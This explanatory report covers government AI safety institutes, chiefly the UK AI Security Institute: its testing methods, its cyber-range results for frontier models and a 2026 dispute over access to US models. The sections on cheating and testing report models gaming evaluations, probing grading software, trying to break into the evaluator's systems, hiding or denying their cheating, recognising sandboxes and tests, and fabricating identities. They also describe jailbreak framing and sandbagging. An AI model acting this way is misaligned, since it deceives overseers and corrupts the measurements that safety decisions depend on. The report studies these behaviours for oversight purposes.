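# Public AI safety institutes and an international network for independent testing of frontier AI

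## What public testing institutes are and what testing, red-teaming and auditing mean

A public AI safety institute is a government-funded technical body that studies and tests advanced AI, especially frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The institutes' official names vary (safety institute, security institute, centre, office), as do their legal powers. Ten such bodies, from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, formed an international network in November 2024. Its mission statement describes the members as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

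### Why governments began to test models themselves

In 2023, governments mostly had to rely on AI companies' own accounts of what their new models could do. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Rishi Sunak complained that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He said that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, that they were racing one another, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) added that companies followed no common standard of testing, that outsiders could not verify the companies' results, and that only governments could run tests touching on national security, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge.

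*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent auditors partly because of two problems with developers testing their own systems. Developers have trouble foreseeing how their systems will cause harm in the outside world, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Commercial deadlines also put pressure on safety staff to narrow a test or approve a release early. Outside testing addresses this pressure fairly directly, but it helps developers find what they have missed only if the tester has enough access.

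Sunak wanted testing to come before legislation, arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disagreed the same day in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023). He called this view of our ignorance "overly bleak" and pointed to years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. His objection is reasonable for harms that researchers had already documented, such as discrimination, but weaker for the abilities of models that did not yet exist, which the new institutes meant to measure.

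The summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 produced two texts. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which assigns developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and calls for more public-sector capability. Ten countries and the EU, without China, met with AI companies and endorsed the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). These governments accepted a growing role in seeing that external evaluations take place before and after release, and planned to share results where they could do so safely. The arrangement was voluntary, though Sunak thought binding requirements would probably follow, as Bracknell News reported in *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*. Britain launched its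 institute at the summit. By spring 2024, the United States, Japan and Singapore also had institutes, and the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council. On 21 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU adopted the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which declares a "shared ambition" to link such bodies in a network.

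### Five words, one invented model

People in the field use "evaluation", "audit" and "test" loosely, often for the same thing. An invented example helps to distinguish them. A company called Lakeside is about to release a model called Heron. Lakeside has told the public that Heron cannot give a novice serious help in growing a dangerous virus, and that its filters would block the request anyway.

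An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A tester asks Heron 200 questions about failed virology experiments, and Heron answers 130 correctly. The score is 65 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 58 to 72 if the questions are a random sample of some larger pool. So Heron has much of the relevant knowledge, which already counts against Lakeside's first claim. The test doesn't measure whether a novice using Heron would succeed in the lab, which would take a slower experiment with human participants.

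Red-teaming means that people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. If one tester gets a growth protocol past Heron's filters by dressing the request up as a screenplay, Lakeside's second claim is false as it stands. Failing to get past the filters is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. After 1,000 independent attempts without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (three divided by the number of attempts, the usual 95 per cent bound). That bound also assumes that future attackers will draw on the same pool of tricks as the testers, but they will draw on a different one.

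An audit is an independent check of a system or company against stated criteria, using records and interviews as well as tests. Within auditing, Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which they define broadly as measuring or analysing a model or organisation, from verification, which establishes whether a specific claim is true. An auditor at Lakeside could learn from the test logs, but not from questioning Heron, that the company ran its virology tests on an earlier version of the model than the one it is about to sell. But an auditor who checks Lakeside against its own safety policy will learn little about Heron's dangers if the policy is weak.

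In certification, a recognised body attests that a product or a company meets a written standard. Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, lists it with auditing, red-teaming and other evaluations as a tool of "AI assurance", which means assessing whether a system deserves trust and communicating the answer. A certificate for Heron would spare a hospital from repeating the tests itself. But it would be only as good as the standard, and it would go out of date quickly, since Lakeside can change the model or the software around it at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

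Regulation is a set of binding rules that an authority enforces. A regulator could order Lakeside to fix its filters or withhold Heron from sale. It would need evaluations and audits to act on, because the rules alone provide no information about Heron. The British institute began with tests but no binding rules. According to its founding paper, it is not a regulator, does not declare any system "safe", and leaves release decisions to others.

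### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

Lakeside's two claims concern different things, so testers have to set up a different experiment for each. A capability test measures what Heron could do at full effort. A safeguard test checks whether the refusal training, filters and monitoring on the finished product stop people from using those abilities. A third kind of test examines tendencies, or propensities, meaning what Heron does of its own accord, such as whether it deceives its operator or works around an instruction to stop. The British founding paper covered all three, listing abilities that help attackers, the limits of safeguards, and "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to a loss of human control.

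Mixing them up produces wrong answers. If a tester puts the virology questions to the finished product and Heron refuses most of them, the low score measures the filters and gives almost no information about Heron's knowledge. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a developer who reports only results with safeguards switched on can make a system look less dangerous than it will be once someone bypasses them.

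Tendencies are probably the hardest of the three to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by Fattahi (2026), describes models learning to tell safety evaluations from real use. Charnock and colleagues cite the evaluator Apollo Research, which found low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not be sure whether they reflected honesty or awareness of the test.

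### Levels of access

Most of what a tester can conclude depends on what the developer lets the tester access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) were the first to make this argument in full, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They borrowed three terms from software security. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs, grey-box access gives a limited view of the system's internals, and white-box access gives a full view. They added a fourth term, "outside-the-box" access, for documents, data and other information about how the company built and deployed the system. As far as they knew in January 2024, outside testers of the leading proprietary models had worked with black-box access and a little documentation. In practice, there are more levels of access than these terms describe.

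The lowest level of access is the public interface, the product as customers get it. Testing through it shows what an ordinary user or a casual attacker would obtain. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this kind of access as the necessary minimum, because the results show how the system behaves in practice and the method works on systems of any design. But if testers get access only after release, they discover dangers at the same time as the public. Rate limits may also keep the sample too small for firm statistics.

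The next level of access is to a version without safeguards, which developers call a "helpful-only" model. It lacks the training that teaches the model to refuse, and its filters are off. The tester can then find out what information Heron can provide, and so what an attacker would gain by breaking the safeguards. The tester can also estimate how much the safeguards contribute by comparing the two versions.

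Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or "chain of thought", before they answer, and companies often hide these from customers. A tester who can read them has a better chance of telling whether Heron failed at a problem, refused it or held back. Testers need to interpret the traces carefully, though. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models, asked to explain their decisions, gave accounts that did not match the process behind them.

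Access to weights and internals is a bigger step. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and its internals include activations, the values it computes while handling an input. Even partial access helps. If testers can see the probability that Heron assigns to each possible next word, they can estimate its performance directly instead of sampling answers repeatedly. If they can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples, they can look for dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, let a program search for attacks that no person would think of, including strings of apparent nonsense.

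Access to a model's internals can also help show that it lacks a given behavior, which is hard to show by questioning it from outside. Casper and colleagues use the example of pandering to users' politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander, while a tester with access to the activations can check whether they encode the user's politics at all. If no classifier can recover the user's politics from the activations, the model can't be pandering to them. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for interpreting activations are imperfect.

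Company records contain information about the company as well as the model, such as what went into the training data, which internal tests gave worse results, and how often the filters miss what they should catch. What a company discloses can be very limited. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an attestation is more useful than no disclosure, but much less useful than the results themselves.

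Casper and colleagues show convincingly that many techniques are impossible with lower levels of access. They also acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones, and that researchers developed several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on openly available models, then transferred them. An outsider can therefore get part of the benefit of greater access without the developer's help. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open in which contexts an auditor needs more than minimum access.

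Charnock and colleagues try to answer that with three levels. AL1 combines black-box access, including helpful-only versions and reasoning traces, with minimal information, and might be enough for a minor update. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information and suits a significant jump in capability. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information and is reserved for cases such as a step change or a release decision that depends on the result. The boundaries are not settled. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. The levels are based on existing literature, expert discussions and the wording of an EU code of practice. They were not derived from a trial in which teams with different access examined the same model, so how many dangers each extra level would catch remains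 a matter of judgement.

Companies object that access leaks secrets. The worry is reasonable, since output probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's architecture. A dishonest tester could also use a helpful-only model for a real cyberattack. Casper and colleagues reply that testers can run white-box methods through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. Nuclear inspectors already work on site. Building an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure was still an open research problem when Casper and colleagues wrote.

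### Elicitation, and why a low score does not prove inability

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of by using prompts, tools and computing budget. If Heron solves 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks on the first try, and has the same independent one-in-ten chance on every attempt at each task, its chance of solving a given task at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. An attacker who can see when a break-in has worked needs only one success. Giving Heron a tool for running code, or software that lets it plan and correct itself over many steps, may raise the figure further without changing the model's weights.

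A test score is closer to a lower bound on a model's ability than to an upper bound. A success shows that the model can do the task, provided it hadn't memorised the answer from its training data. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also have refused, been prompted poorly, lacked a tool or performed badly on purpose. The British institute's founding paper called this problem the "evaluation-capability gap" and made it a research topic. To argue that a model lacks an ability, a tester has to rule out the other explanations. Fine-tuning is one of the better ways to do this because it gives a more reliable upper bound.

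Charnock and colleagues treat time as a form of access, alongside access to the model and information about it. They find that evaluators with three weeks or less can seldom design new tests, build tools around the model or repeat runs that broke. The EU code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time also has a drawback for testers, since the developer may keep changing the model, leaving them with thorough results about a version that is never released.

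### Four jobs

A public institute may do research, testing, standards work or enforcement, but few countries give all four jobs to one body. Research improves the science, for instance by working out how to test for deception. Testing applies the science to a particular model. Standards work turns the science into guidance on how others should test or what counts as adequate protection. Enforcement means compelling a company to hand something over, change something or stop.

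The founding texts put much more emphasis on research, standards and testing than on enforcement. In Seoul, governments agreed to align their work on "research, standards and testing", according to the UK Government's press release. The network's mission statement lists research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries, and gives members no enforcement role. The Seoul Declaration, which the UK Government also published, mentions "supervisory bodies", but as one kind of institution alongside safety institutes. The EU AI Office combines the roles, since it belongs to the network and supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

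The division affects how much access an institute gets. Casper and colleagues observe that, without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit what they show. If Lakeside declines to provide a helpful-only version of Heron, an institute with no enforcement power can ask again, test the public version, or tell the public that Lakeside refused.

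## The UK AI Security Institute and how it tests a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It gets models through voluntary agreements with developers, and has no legal power to demand a model, inspect a company's records or delay a release. DSIT (2026) said in its annual report for 2025–26 that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models.

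### Money, staff and leadership

According to its website, AISI is a directorate of DSIT, so it is part of a ministry and not an independent agency. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) called the department "now scrapped" in August, but AISI's website still listed the institute as part of DSIT at the end of November.

DSIT reports that its research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30 includes £240 million for AISI. That averages £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million AISI has given as its annual funding. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the new money covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million a year. AISI also has priority access to the country's public supercomputers and can award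 more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

AISI mainly needs to pay for expertise. It has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. The civil service normally fills posts through fair and open competition, which is slow. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which oversees recruitment, exempt appointments from this requirement when the needs of the service justify it. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the Commission and AISI devised a way to assess candidates quickly. AISI used such an exemption to appoint its Head of Testing for 24 months in April 2025, according to the Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025). It did so because it needed skills the Civil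 Service did not then have, according to DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024*.

AISI tells applicants that it can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but that other staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Below the senior leadership, pay goes up to £145,000 a year. Many recruits turned down packages worth millions at AI companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Short contracts bring in people who know how the companies work, but some of them will presumably go back to the companies whose models they tested. After joining, AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest.

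The institute's leadership changed almost completely in the second half of 2026. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ in August. Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute now has two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete is a technology founder, and Burnikell has spent a decade in government departments.

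### From "Safety" to "Security"

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. When Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed the name, he said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The change added more to AISI's work than it removed. AISI went on to publish work on how criminals will use AI, on fraud and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also kept publishing research that few people would call security, including studies of how chatbots change political opinions, why models flatter their users and how much AI raises productivity at work. Its research areas still include loss of human control, one of the founding concerns of 2023, under the headings of alignment, control and autonomy.

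### One evaluation from agreement to publication

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI tested the model's safety and, according to The Star, was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for that purpose.

An evaluation of an unreleased model starts with an agreement. AISI has announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and it has tested some models jointly with the US centre. The terms vary by model. For example, AISI could read the full reasoning of Mythos Preview, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. AISI also claims "privileged access" to how companies develop their models, while The Star reports that AISI's researchers get no information about how the top models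 are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss only their safety methods with AISI.

AISI then chooses which risks to test. Its research covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, the strength of safeguards, and whether models behave as intended or could escape human control. For Mythos Preview, it published results on cyberattacks, the danger that had made Anthropic hold the model back.

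AISI then designs tasks, using two kinds for cyberattacks. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a hidden string of characters by exploiting a weakness in a target system. AISI sorts these tasks into levels from non-expert to expert. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and relies on expert estimates for the rest. Each task tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also built simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over fully, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

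Elicitation depends on the tools and limits that testers choose. AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access. To measure maximum capability in its cyber tests, AISI also routinely allowed internet access and had the developer's cyber filters switched off. It explained this after an incident in July 2026 in which agents under test acted against real people and organisations. Each attempt had a budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. It was up to 50 million tokens for the harder capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million for a range.

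AISI runs its tests with Inspect, a software framework it built and released as open source in April 2024. Inspect handles prompts, tool use and multi-turn conversations, and it can have a second model grade the answers. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests and a toolkit for sandboxes, closed-off computing environments where an agent can act without affecting anything outside. Because the code is public, another institute can repeat a test with the same settings, and DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point. An agent in a sandbox can still work out where it is. In April 2026 AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox, despite countermeasures, and had inferred a human operator's identity. This is especially a problem for tests of a model's tendencies.

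After the runs, AISI's researchers read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic review of 6,390 transcripts, many as long as dozens of printed pages, for refusals, failed tools and other faults. Nobody can read that much closely for every model, so AISI has built software, including Inspect Scout and Transect, to find the passages that need a human reader.

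AISI reports the problems it finds to the developer. For example, its red team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix such flaws and report back.

After testing, the institute publishes only some of its findings. AISI released its Mythos findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It also publishes summaries such as the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, in which it showed that models had progressed from completing apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. AISI shares much of its other research only with certain government agencies and companies.

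### What ten attempts on a simulated network can show

Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" from start to finish in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

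In May 2026 AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

It is tempting to rank the models by these results, but ten attempts are very few. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a rough idea of which underlying success rates are compatible with a result. The Wilson interval, which behaves better than the textbook formula in small samples, includes every rate from which the observed share of successes is no more than 1.96 standard errors away. If p is the observed share, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96, its two ends are

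(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10 this becomes (0.300 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11 to 60 per cent.

| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

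The intervals for GPT-5.5 and the two versions of Mythos overlap widely. The only two intervals that do not overlap are those for Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos. Overlap does not prove that two rates are equal, but if both versions of Mythos had the same chance of finishing, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would still occur about 37 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). To reliably detect a difference between true rates of 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would need around 40 attempts with each model, which would be expensive because each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

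One genuine success in ten attempts is enough to show that a model can finish this range, and Mythos Preview had three. The newer version is probably better, because it also finished a range that the older one could not. But the intervals apply only to this simulated network. Running the same range a thousand times would narrow them without showing how the model would do on a different network.

More varied tasks would help with that, and the evidence from such tasks also indicates that Mythos Preview was a big step up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and puts the model around seven months ahead of the trend. AISI's own capture-the-flag suite can no longer distinguish between the leading models. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time,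 and it also solved the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

The ranges are also easier than most real targets. They have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had gained access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and is now building ranges with active defences.

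### Cheating can make a score too high

In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Without being prompted to cheat, the models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

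AISI found the attempts with an automated monitor, a language model that reads the full record of each run. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are lower bounds, because the monitor misses some cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter more than ability.

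In one case AISI misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Cheating weakens the rule that a success proves a model can do a task, while a failure doesn't prove that it can't. A model that found the answer online has shown that it can search, but not necessarily that it can solve the problem itself. If every cheating run by GPT-5.4 had ended in an undetected success, its measured success rate could have been 14 percentage points too high, or more if the monitor had missed some cheating runs.

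Asking the models whether they cheated doesn't solve the problem, because they did not consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its results. That assurance is reasonable for now, but it depends on readers noticing when a model cheats. AISI expects this to get harder as models become more capable, and longer runs will give its staff more to read.

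### A small computing budget can make a score too low

The other finding from that summer, by contrast, is that a test can understate what a model can do. AISI ran frontier models on several sets of tasks with token budgets from small to very large and tracked how the results changed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes that an agent's capability is a curve over the computing budget, and that a single score is one point on that curve. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is a lower bound on the agent's capability.

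Capping token budgets used to do little harm. AISI had explained earlier in the year that older models lost track of long tasks and stopped improving early, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Newer models use the extra budget to explore, check their work and recover from mistakes. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on sets of software tasks by about 25 per cent.

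A token cap affects long tasks most, because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. No model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview's success rate of 3 in 10 was measured at 100 million tokens, and at 20 million AISI would have reported zero for every model.

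A larger token budget greatly increases AISI's headline measure, the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it is an extrapolation, as the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described it in May. The budget also affects the estimated speed of progress. In February AISI calculated, using the small budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. Over the past year the trend is about 60 per cent steeper with the large budget.

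One exception was HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, where every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit.

A small fixed token budget is still useful because it makes models from different years comparable. Without the cap, the latest models also succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. But a minister who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do needs results from tests with a large budget. Those results will also become relevant to poorer attackers as tokens get cheaper. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one at which a model's results stop improving.

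### Testing without the power to stop a release

In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked in October 2026 whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Part of the worry is that AISI's testing gives developers credibility. A company can tell customers and ministers that a government laboratory has examined its model, and can release the model whatever the laboratory found.

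AISI's main reply is that developers act on what it finds. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies told the New York Times. It can also point to its founding paper, which ruled out declaring any system safe. AISI describes its job on its website as informing governments and supporting companies' own safety decisions.

The published record gives only limited support to the charge that AISI's testing lends credibility to the models it tests. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its Mythos report was a warning to anyone who runs a poorly defended network. A developer would find it hard to present either as a seal of approval. Still, an official finding that a model is better at hacking than any before it is also advertising, at least to customers who want a powerful model.

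AISI's reply is much more convincing for safeguards than for capabilities. If the red team finds a way past a filter, the developer can fix the filter before release and AISI can attack it again. To deal with a model's ability to take over a company network, the developer would have to retrain the model or restrict who may use it. Anthropic did restrict Mythos Preview, but it had announced that decision before AISI published anything, so the case is not evidence that AISI can bring about a restriction that a company does not want.

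Outsiders also can't check how often developers fix the flaws AISI reports, because so much of the exchange is confidential. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as the working anthrax recipe the red team extracted from a chatbot, but they don't apply to simple counts. AISI could publish how many serious flaws it reported for each model and how many remained unfixed on the day of release, so that the public could judge whether the voluntary arrangement works.

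Parliament could give the power to stop a release to a regulator that relies on AISI's tests, rather than to AISI itself. This would leave the institute free to do research and keep its working relationship with the companies. Without any such law, AISI's access depends on the goodwill of developers and, for most of the leading models, of the US government. In September 2026, AISI lost access to American models because of a dispute.

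## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a powerful model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without giving it to AISI first. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI could not insist on access because its agreements with developers are voluntary. In October a British minister announced that AISI was testing the latest models after all.

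### Events from June to October

The US government had already cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models once, in June, when a Commerce Department order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 led Anthropic to disable both models worldwide (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic, but Mythos 5 came back only for a set of American organisations. By August the White House was deciding who could join the programmes through which Anthropic and OpenAI share their most sensitive models, according to a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and the White House called participation voluntary.

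That month, the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect Britain. The Financial Times reported this, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

Anthropic then offered Mythos 5.1, which it described as its most advanced model for cybersecurity and biology, only to vetted American organisations. AISI had never before missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, The Indian Express reported. By his account, Anthropic had not singled out AISI,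 although the company had made an exception for AISI with Mythos Preview in April. He added that AISI still received some of the world's most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico published its story two days later. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the story to apply to these launches and traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

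AISI kept publishing results for models it already had. At the end of September it reported that in 29.2 per cent of runs GPT-6 Astra had carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which slip malicious code into software that other people rely on. The model invented fake identities to carry out the attacks, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

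On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The interruption may have been longer, since 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the Telegraph's report.

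### What officials confirmed

De Zoete confirmed that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, and Narayan confirmed the tests of Gemini 4 Argon, but nobody has confirmed the White House request under their own name. The Greek article *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, from Enikos.gr, describes Politico's sources as a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior US official. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that an unnamed British official then confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg. Because officials of both governments gave the same account, the request very probably took place. Publicly, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

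There is much less evidence that the White House was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1. Some British officials suspected it, but the Financial Times had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika. The senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", which fits the suspicion. That claim is harder to reconcile with AISI's early tests of GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had finished reviewing Astra first.

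Narayan's announcement also leaves the extent of the reversal unclear. The one model he named came from Google, but the reported request concerned Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's new models. By late November Anthropic had given vetted organisations a successor to Mythos 5.1, but the model's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, names no outside tester.

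The government's secrecy makes it hard for the public to know when AISI loses access. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a member of Parliament asked in January which companies had provided models before release, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request to meet, and had then proposed a date when members were away.

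### Why Washington wanted to go first

The senior US official gave two reasons for the request: the companies are American, and the White House wanted to make sure that "US systems" were secure before partners received the models. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) kept the phrase "US systems", which could refer to American computer networks that a model might attack, but Bloomberg understood it to mean the models themselves.

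If the official meant networks, a delay makes some sense. A model that finds security flaws better than its predecessors gives whoever has it first an advantage, and American defenders could use the time to fix their software. US officials could also have pointed to recent accidents. In the week of the Politico story, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without authorisation, and AISI had its own testing accident in July.

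The argument is weaker for Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, which had already launched when the story appeared. Keeping them from AISI would protect little except the versions without cyber filters, which AISI routinely asks for. An American review also does not require a British delay, since the two governments' institutes have tested models jointly before.

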